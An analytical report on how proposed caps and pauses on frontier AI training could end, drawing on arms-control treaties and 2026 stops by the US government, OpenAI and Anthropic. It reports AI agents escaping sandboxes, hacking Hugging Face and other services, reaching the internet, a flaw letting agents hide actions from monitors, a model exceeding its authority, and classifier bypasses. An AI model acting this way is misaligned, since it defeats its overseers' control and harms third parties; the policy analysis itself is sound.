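The naval treaty is the closest to a compute cap because it set numerical limits on a technology that was still improving. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons. Finke's appendix lists the treaty's duration as 24 years. The official text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (the FCDO), shows that it took effect on 17 August 1923 and could end on 31 December 1936, about 13 years and four months later.

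No party could withdraw before 1936, although one at war could suspend most of its obligations. The limits on battleships largely held, but navies competed in building ships that fell outside them. The treaty defined a battleship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of over 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, so navies built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. A compute cap could similarly push developers towards better algorithms. The naval powers responded to the cruiser building with a treaty in 1930 that limited cruisers as well. According to the text at the National Library of New Zealand, the 1930 treaty also scheduled a conference for 1935 to write a successor.

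Japan walked out of that conference. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty meant to last until the end of 1942, according to another text at the National Library of New Zealand. By then Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and builders laid her keel in November 1937. Other governments knew from the two-year notice that the cap was ending, but not what Japan would build afterwards. The end of the cap also couldn't bring back the battleships that governments had scrapped under the earlier treaty, some of them still under construction.

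The NPT, by contrast, began with a fixed term and became permanent. Several countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, didn't want to renounce them forever while others kept theirs. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority could extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a formal vote. Countries that had hoped to use the next renewal to press for disarmament lost that opportunity, though they could still withdraw.

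Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, though Finke gives the period as six. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, even though many members never recognised its withdrawal.

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. The treaty let each country withdraw if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its interests, so Russia had no legal way to block him. A treaty with no end date can therefore guarantee its limits only for the length of its notice period.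 The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate agreement on nuclear missiles.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. They extended the treaty in 2021, two days before it would have expired. But inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Monitoring ended years before the limit did, whereas the usual fear is that inspectors will stay on after a pause ends.

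### What should loosen a cap?

Finke's survey also covers treaties on biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of the treaties he examined states criteria for ending once its purpose has been met. Their exit clauses mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Such criteria would be of little use in a nuclear treaty, since nobody expects nuclear weapons to become safe to spread. But supporters of an AI cap expect it to become unnecessary, so they need a kind of clause that has little precedent.

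Finke calls a stated event that raises the limit a relaxation condition. If the event ends the agreement altogether, it is a termination condition. He wants a relaxation condition to do four things:

- track the real risk, even when companies or governments try to game it (accuracy);
- leave no doubt about whether members have met it (verifiability);
- let states change their minds (sovereignty);
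- resemble something that has worked before (precedent).

He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He then rates seven options:

| What would loosen or end the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition, so all members must agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
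| One state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and in society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are generous. A period without incidents gets "medium" for accuracy, although Finke doubts that such a period under the cap would show that larger systems were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident. A global project might become more powerful than the states that founded it, and any country whose membership was required could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

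Progress in safety is the only option that he rates highly for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one example he cites, Anthropic paid testers to get past a filter on harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours, none of them had got the system to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for relaxing the cap, members would have relied on a safeguard that soon failed.

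Finke would therefore start the cap at once and have members decide the conditions for relaxing it later. He takes the idea from the ozone treaties but reverses their order. In 1985 governments agreed to study the problem, and two years later they wrote binding limits on harmful chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

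Suppose that in the fifth year Washington wants to lift the cap and Beijing wants to keep it. Washington could end the cap under Finke's plan by rejecting every proposed condition and extension, while Beijing could preserve it under the draft by Scher and colleagues by refusing every relaxation. If members did agree on conditions under Finke's plan, there would be no second end date, so conditions that nobody could meet would make the cap indefinite, though any member could still withdraw.

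A fixed cap could also become less effective over five years because, as Finke accepts, better methods would keep improving the systems that developers could train under it. Unless members lowered the cap or restricted research, they might still be negotiating over a limit that no longer restrained much.

### Testing the four-month notice

Finke chose four months' notice in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. According to Epoch AI figures that he cites, the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allowed 12 months, while the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months. If members gave notice when construction began, they would be free to train again by the time the outside country was ready.

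This works only if they notice at once. If construction takes B months and members discover it after d months, the longest notice that still frees them in time is

N = B − d

If members discover a four-month build after six weeks, N is two and a half months, and if they discover a 12-month build after the same delay, it is ten and a half. So four months could be too long or far too short, depending on who is building and how closely others are watching. Members could recover a few weeks if they had more chips than the outsider and could train faster.

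The size of the cap matters even more. Finke assumes a limit close to what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, and warns that the notice period would have to change if smaller facilities were enough. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the lower cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Those chips draw about 0.7 megawatts, less than a thousandth of a gigawatt-scale site, so an outsider could put them in an existing building. Members would then get almost no warning from construction and would have to rely on tracking the chips.

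In his scenario, the United States or China would already own its data centres when it gave notice. It could spend four months preparing its data and code, then start training on the first permitted day. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations about a month later. The other members would have about five months' warning and would probably give notice themselves within days. In practice, notice from either country would end the agreement for everyone, as Japan's notice did in 1934.

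### Easy exit or hard exit

A government will join a risky agreement more readily if it can leave, but this also means its partners can rely on the agreement less. In "Loosening the Ties that Bind" (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term as a way for governments to learn how the treaty worked before committing themselves for longer. In a later study of a random sample of treaties, she found that states were more likely to set an end date when they were unsure how an agreement would turn out.

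Governments considering an AI cap would be very unsure, which favours a short treaty term. They would also fear that a rival might race ahead, which favours a long notice period and heavy penalties for leaving. Four months' notice is short compared with other treaties. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

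A treaty's exit clause may matter less than what members gain by staying. The 1985 ozone convention and the 2015 Paris climate agreement have almost identical exit terms. A state must wait four years before giving notice under the first and three under the second, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Nobody has left the ozone convention or its Montreal Protocol, whereas the United States left Paris in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and then gave notice again. Companies had found substitutes for most ozone-depleting chemicals, and the protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. A government that leaves Paris can burn more coal and still benefit when other countries limit their emissions.

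On this comparison, AI looks more like climate than ozone, because no substitute gives a country everything that a more capable general system might. Scher and colleagues try to change the incentives by letting only members own large numbers of AI chips. That could keep smaller countries in the agreement for as long as the two leading powers controlled the supply of chips, but it wouldn't keep the leading powers in.

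A treaty could also run for a short fixed term with no early exit. The naval treaty had no early exit, and Finke says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI. A government that joined for two years would know the most it could lose, and its partners could rely on it for the full term. But all members could stockpile chips and designs to use the day the treaty expired. They could raise the cap in steps at the end, but they would have to agree on the steps before signing, when each still needed the others' consent.

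### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The United States and China have accepted one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little, since neither had announced a plan to do otherwise, and they set up no inspections.

Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on sharing the technology and its benefits. In September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States has limited China's computing through export controls, which it can tighten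 or relax alone. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks about advanced AI, but have not agreed to cap it. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path in which senior officials communicate directly in the second stage and negotiations over a training cap begin in the third.

A cap would also have to satisfy both the United States and China, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. Since existing models would stay in use, the United States would start with better ones and China would have to accept second place for a time. Japan accepted a similar position in 1922, when it agreed to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that moderates feared the cost of an arms race, and that the head of Japan's delegation saw an advantage in a smaller American fleet. Twelve years later,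 a different Japanese government wanted equality and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The United States would have its own objection to the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. They accept that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and it would give Beijing a veto over when American companies could train larger models. An administration that rejects international control of AI is unlikely to agree to those terms, even if it could withdraw easily.

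## AI development stops observed in 2026

By early December 2026, no government had capped frontier AI training and no treaty limited it. But during the year the American government and two companies each stopped some AI work, and much of that work has restarted. These stops are the closest thing to direct evidence of how a pause on frontier AI ends. Much of that evidence comes from the companies that stopped, which had reasons to appear careful.

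| Stop | What stopped | How long | Who decided on the restart | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, June | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | The US government | A new filter and a commitment to protocols for later releases |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI | Tighter research environments and more monitoring |
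| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | A bar on internet access, and software repairs |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | OpenAI | The release stayed off when the press reported it |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Anthropic | Some environments stayed paused |
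| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | Restricted clusters, and staff moved to safety work |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

### A government order against two finished models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. As Perez explains, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In the public version, filters called classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it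 withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

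Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. According to Perez, existing laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of staged return tied to evidence.

The evidence was unusually easy to check because it only required testing whether the new classifier stopped the known trick. But the directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether officials named this condition at the start or settled for it later. Blocking one trick also gives little assurance about undiscovered ones. For example, members of the public soon beat an earlier Anthropic filter that had held up against paid testers.

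The order kept people from using two finished models but left Anthropic free to train others. It probably slowed research a little, because the company's foreign employees could no longer use its newest models in their work. Restoring access to a finished model is much easier than restarting a research programme, because the parameters are still on the servers and no one has to rebuild a team or repeat a training run.

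OpenAI also held back a finished product that month when it delayed GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request. *The Guardian*, which Perez cites, reported the delay on 26 June and the release on 9 July.

### OpenAI's stops in August and September

OpenAI halted some development after its own agents escaped from a test. Perez recounts that in July about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

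OpenAI said on 18 August that it had immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, while engineers strengthened the research environments and tried to break out of them. Another reason for caution was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules.

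OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and it gathered that evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations, which continued. Allowing this work avoided one of the problems with an indefinite global cap, which might forbid the experiments that could show the cap was no longer needed. OpenAI later gave 28 August as the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026).

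Some of the changes outlasted the pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. OpenAI also said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. The August pause seems to have ended too early, at least for containment, although most of the argument about pauses concerns whether they would last too long. Pausing a second time was easy because OpenAI needed nobody's permission.

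During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It resumed training on 1 October.

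One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version. The pause also helped people outside OpenAI, who could now install a safer version.

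The case for restarting rested on OpenAI's report that it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. A route that takes more effort could still exist. The agents doing the testing were also no more capable than the models OpenAI already had, but the purpose of resuming was to train better ones, which might find a way out that the testing agents missed.

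METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

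OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September that cited *The Wall Street Journal* (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority. Work on the series continued, and by the end of November Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, was writing about GPT-6.2 Astra and its "high" rating for self-improvement.

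### Anthropic drops a pledge, then stops anyway

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for the next level of capability. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

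The change reflects the fear that a company that pauses during a close race can't catch up. But a close race is also when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety, so the revision weakens the promise when it would have mattered most. The episode also shows how easily a voluntary commitment can end, since Anthropic only had to publish a new document.

Dario Amodei (2026) has since promised, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI in the newsletter thezvi, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. The old pledge at least tied a pause to requirements the company had written down.

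Yet Anthropic has stopped or delayed work several times since it dropped the pledge. It held Mythos back from general use between February and June. Amodei later estimated that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company post dated 31 August, describes how the company suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Some of those environments stayed paused.

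By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. Eleven weeks later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and stronger protection against theft of their parameters. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay doesn't affect the models customers already use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay beyond six weeks if it isn't satisfied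 with its progress by January.

Anthropic has used the time for work that will probably outlast the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from capabilities teams, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic could move those people back in January, but returning its software and clusters to the old standard would make no sense.

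Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If the finished model were also six weeks late, the delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead or a ninth of a 12-month one. A company could absorb one or two such delays, but it would soon lose its lead if it delayed every generation by a similar amount and its rivals did not.

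### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

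There is some evidence that the newest models speed up the development of their successors. Tech Trenches reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

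The rule delays progress by less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model equals 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven. With four such models a year, the delay adds up to about nine days in the first case and 28 in the second. The wait delays progress most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when caution is most useful.

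Safety researchers can use the new model straight away. This fits Bostrom's expectation that safety work goes fastest once people can study a finished system, though he had in mind a pause of months or years. It is hard to decide what counts as safety work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could reduce accidents and make the model a better research assistant. Amodei has suggested that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches complains that his essay describes no one who would check the 14 days or keep a public log of how Anthropic uses the model.

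### How far the restarts can be generalised

The 2026 stops show that companies can halt particular kinds of frontier work for days or weeks and then resume. OpenAI did this twice within three months. Whoever imposed a stop could lift it without the consent of a rival, a legislature or a foreign government, and this was also true of the June directive. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, has lasted so long partly because ending it requires the agreement of many other parties.

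The companies also had a strong reason to finish the repairs quickly, because each week without training cost them money and perhaps customers. An agency that ran a general halt would bear few of those losses and might be blamed for any accident after the restart. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 took place under those conditions and lasted more than three times as long as planned. The June directive is weak evidence that an AI agency would act faster, because it concerned one company's products and a single known fault, which Anthropic could fix itself.

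These stops were too short to test the danger of a compute overhang. Using the earlier round figures for chips and algorithms, effective computing power grows 7.5 times a year, or about 6% in 11 days and 26% in six weeks. A two-year freeze would allow a 56-fold increase. OpenAI also kept its chips and researchers, so it could restart with the same equipment and people, whereas a halt of several years might scatter both.

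There is slightly more evidence on competition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its September pause did hurt it competitively. OpenAI gave no figure, and losing time or sales doesn't mean that it lost its position permanently. By late November it had a newer Astra model of its own.

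Anthropic also kept releasing products while it delayed the next generation. It held back the general release of some newer models until it had better classifiers against misuse, but customers could buy two new models in the same month that pretraining was due to start, which reduced the loss from the delay. A general halt on new frontier models would deprive every company of such sales, although it would also remove the fear of being overtaken by the others.

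The companies kept most of their new safeguards, as one would hope after a security failure. None of these stops created a new public body with its own budget and powers, so they provide no evidence about whether a government would dismantle the inspectorate or chip controls that a long halt would need. The year's only government-ordered stop did not restrict training and ended before anyone had to build such a system.

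### The dispute over pauses that nobody can see

Some critics doubt that Anthropic's November delay was a pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

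Both objections are reasonable, but some evidence suggests that the delay was not entirely invented. Anthropic had to file a prospectus before its shares began trading on 19 November, and the 26 October version disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. The filing listed the delay among the risks to investors, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

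Other readers of the post pointed out that moving more than 100 people away from capability work is expensive, and that many of them would know if the reason they had been given was false. One commenter thought somebody would then blow the whistle. Another argued that faking a pause would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain. These arguments make a simple lie unlikely, but they are weaker against the suspicion that the company relabelled a natural gap between training runs as a pause, since employees might honestly disagree about whether it counted as one.

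Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors saw little cost in the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

Amodei partly agrees with such doubts. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants a law that binds every frontier developer. In the meantime, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment when Anthropic made it and OpenAI followed, but thinks neither company has fully kept it, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. In METR's report on Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

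OpenAI has the same difficulty with its rivals. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes shared safety standards. According to the Free Press Journal, the company complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules. OpenAI also promises to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

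Regular perplexity figures could show whether a company's models had stopped improving, which matters more to the public than whether a particular training run was late. But the company would publish the figures itself and could leave out unannounced models. A pause of a few weeks might not show up if the figures came out every few months.

An evaluator inside Anthropic could find out more. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so each cluster's activity records should show whether one had begun. Establishing that the run would otherwise have started in November is harder. The evaluator would need the company's plans from before the decision and evidence that the chips and data were ready in time. If they weren't, Anthropic may have delayed a run that could not have started then anyway.

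## Proposals for phased limits

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop work and when it was safe to resume. Several proposals would replace the companies' judgement with a rule that a regulator or auditor could tighten or loosen as evidence came in. Most would slow frontier development temporarily.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". As Lifland and colleagues quote it, the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the means to slow down, and there are many ways to use such means. These are the main designs:

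| Design | What the authority can adjust | How the limit loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a failed test | The result that counts as failure | The model passes a harder set of tests |
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | The percentages | The authority lowers them |
| Cap and tax on research computing | The cap and the tax rates | A company wins approval for its safety plan |
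| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | The number of days or months | The authority shortens the wait |
| Capability threshold | The level of the threshold | A company shows that its safeguards are good enough |
| Minimum warning time | The capability and chips allowed | Inspectors become faster at finding violators |
| Cap on monthly risk | The permitted risk | Assessors find that the risk has fallen |

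### Stopping when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), described an early version of the test-based design. Evaluators would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and any similar models, hold back their release and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. During the pause, the first developer would contain the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards.

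Under this plan, a failed test starts the pause, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked everyone to stop at once. A company would never have to stop if its own models and its rivals' models all passed. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming harder than the test for stopping. Suppose a model fails if it completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If the developer could resume at 19%, chance differences between test runs might start and end the pause repeatedly. Requiring 10% would prevent this, but the pause would last longer.

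Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who decides when to resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. Developers could instead sign a contract and decide together, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes, although a company could still pay the penalty and carry on. In the third version, all the developers hire the same auditor, who tells them when to stop and when they may resume. If the law requires the pause, a regulator decides, with advice from the auditor.

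They thought the shared auditor was especially promising because a contract among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, and hiring an auditor would be easier than passing a statute. But companies might refuse to give one auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, cites an expert survey in which 93% of the 51 respondents agreed that AI laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify how dangerous the capabilities must be, and the paper doesn't set a threshold either.

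### Dividing up the computing power

Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, propose four options for the United States. The simplest is a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They see this as a stopgap until the government can enforce something less severe.

The second option sets minimum shares of a company's computing power for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish its safety code and results. If it used the safety share to improve its models, its competitors would benefit from work it had paid for.

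Publication could also make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

They expect the safety work to advance capability about as much as 5% of a company's computing would. Added to the 5% that the minimums leave for capability research, that makes 10%. Gan, whose model of AI risk uses their figures, assumes that a company normally spends half its computing on capability research, and that quadrupling this amount doubles the speed of research. Cutting the share from 50% to 10% would then reduce the speed to about 45% of normal. If the company's total computing doubled every six months, it would regain its old amount of research computing after about 14 months, though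 it would still be behind where it would have been without the rule. To hold the pace down, the government would have to keep raising the minimums, but they already take up 95% of the company's computing.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero would limit research computing directly. He cites an estimate that the final training run took only about a tenth of one laboratory's research and development computing in one year. His plan would cap the total computing each company may use in a year, impose a rising tax on use just below that cap, and separately cap single training runs.

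Calero gives no tax rates, but suppose a company's compute is capped at 100 units a year. The first 40 are untaxed, the next 30 are taxed at 50%, and the last 30 are taxed at 200%. If a unit costs $1 million before tax, using all 100 costs $175 million, and the last unit costs $3 million. The company would run its most valuable experiments and drop the least valuable. As AI research became more profitable, the company would pay for more units. The tax would therefore slow research less each year unless the government raised the rates, but the company still couldn't exceed 100 units.

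A company could earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. This would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

Calero prefers an adjustable brake to a short pause because he thinks time is most useful when AI is close to a dangerous capability but has not reached it. Researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A six-month pause before that period would only delay it, and the resulting overhang might shorten it. A slowly rising cap would reduce the overhang. He admits that nobody may know when the useful period has begun, and that prolonging it gives thieves more time to steal a model.

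To address unemployment, Calero tentatively suggests a different tax, on the use of AI systems, with higher rates for more capable ones. Companies could avoid a high rate by switching to models whose parameters anyone can download.

### Waiting before using the newest model

A government could also restrict which models help with research, without limiting computing. Dario Amodei set out five principles for a law on 30 November, and Diario TI reports that one of them is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. During that time, a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei as saying the period would "function as a control rod", meaning it would keep AI from speeding up its own development uncontrollably.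 Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter version of this waiting period.

Lifland and colleagues' third option works much the same way but with a longer delay. Only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier could help with AI research. Lifland and colleagues would like exemptions for safety work too, but would drop them if companies abused them.

By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's rule, a 90-day wait sets research back 15 days if the new model would speed it up by 20%, and 45 days if the model would double its speed. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research therefore have less reason to object to the rule, as Lifland and colleagues point out. The rule would also give the public time to use a model before it helped build its successor, and delay when a capable model could sabotage that work.

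A waiting period is also fairly easy to end. Developers could start using models they had already trained, but no idle chips would have piled up. The auditors would no longer need to decide what counts as AI research, though they might have other duties by then.

### Limits on capability

Under Amodei's other principles, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train or internally use a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Regulators could block a training run, a release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, which Amodei compares to bank supervision.

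Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Under his plan, regulators would stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level unless its safety had improved to match. A qualified agency, such as the federal testing body CAISSI, would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no figures. Unlike a compute cap, a capability threshold doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. But before a training run, a developer can calculate how much computing it will use and can only predict the finished model's capabilities. The agency would have to act on that prediction to stop a dangerous run before it starts.

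On the same day, OpenAI published a similar proposal by its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods became more trustworthy and people's capabilities grew. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

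Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for such a limit eight days earlier. He thought AI could help to produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He and OpenAI's leaders want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each correct token in a text of n tokens, then

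perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ]

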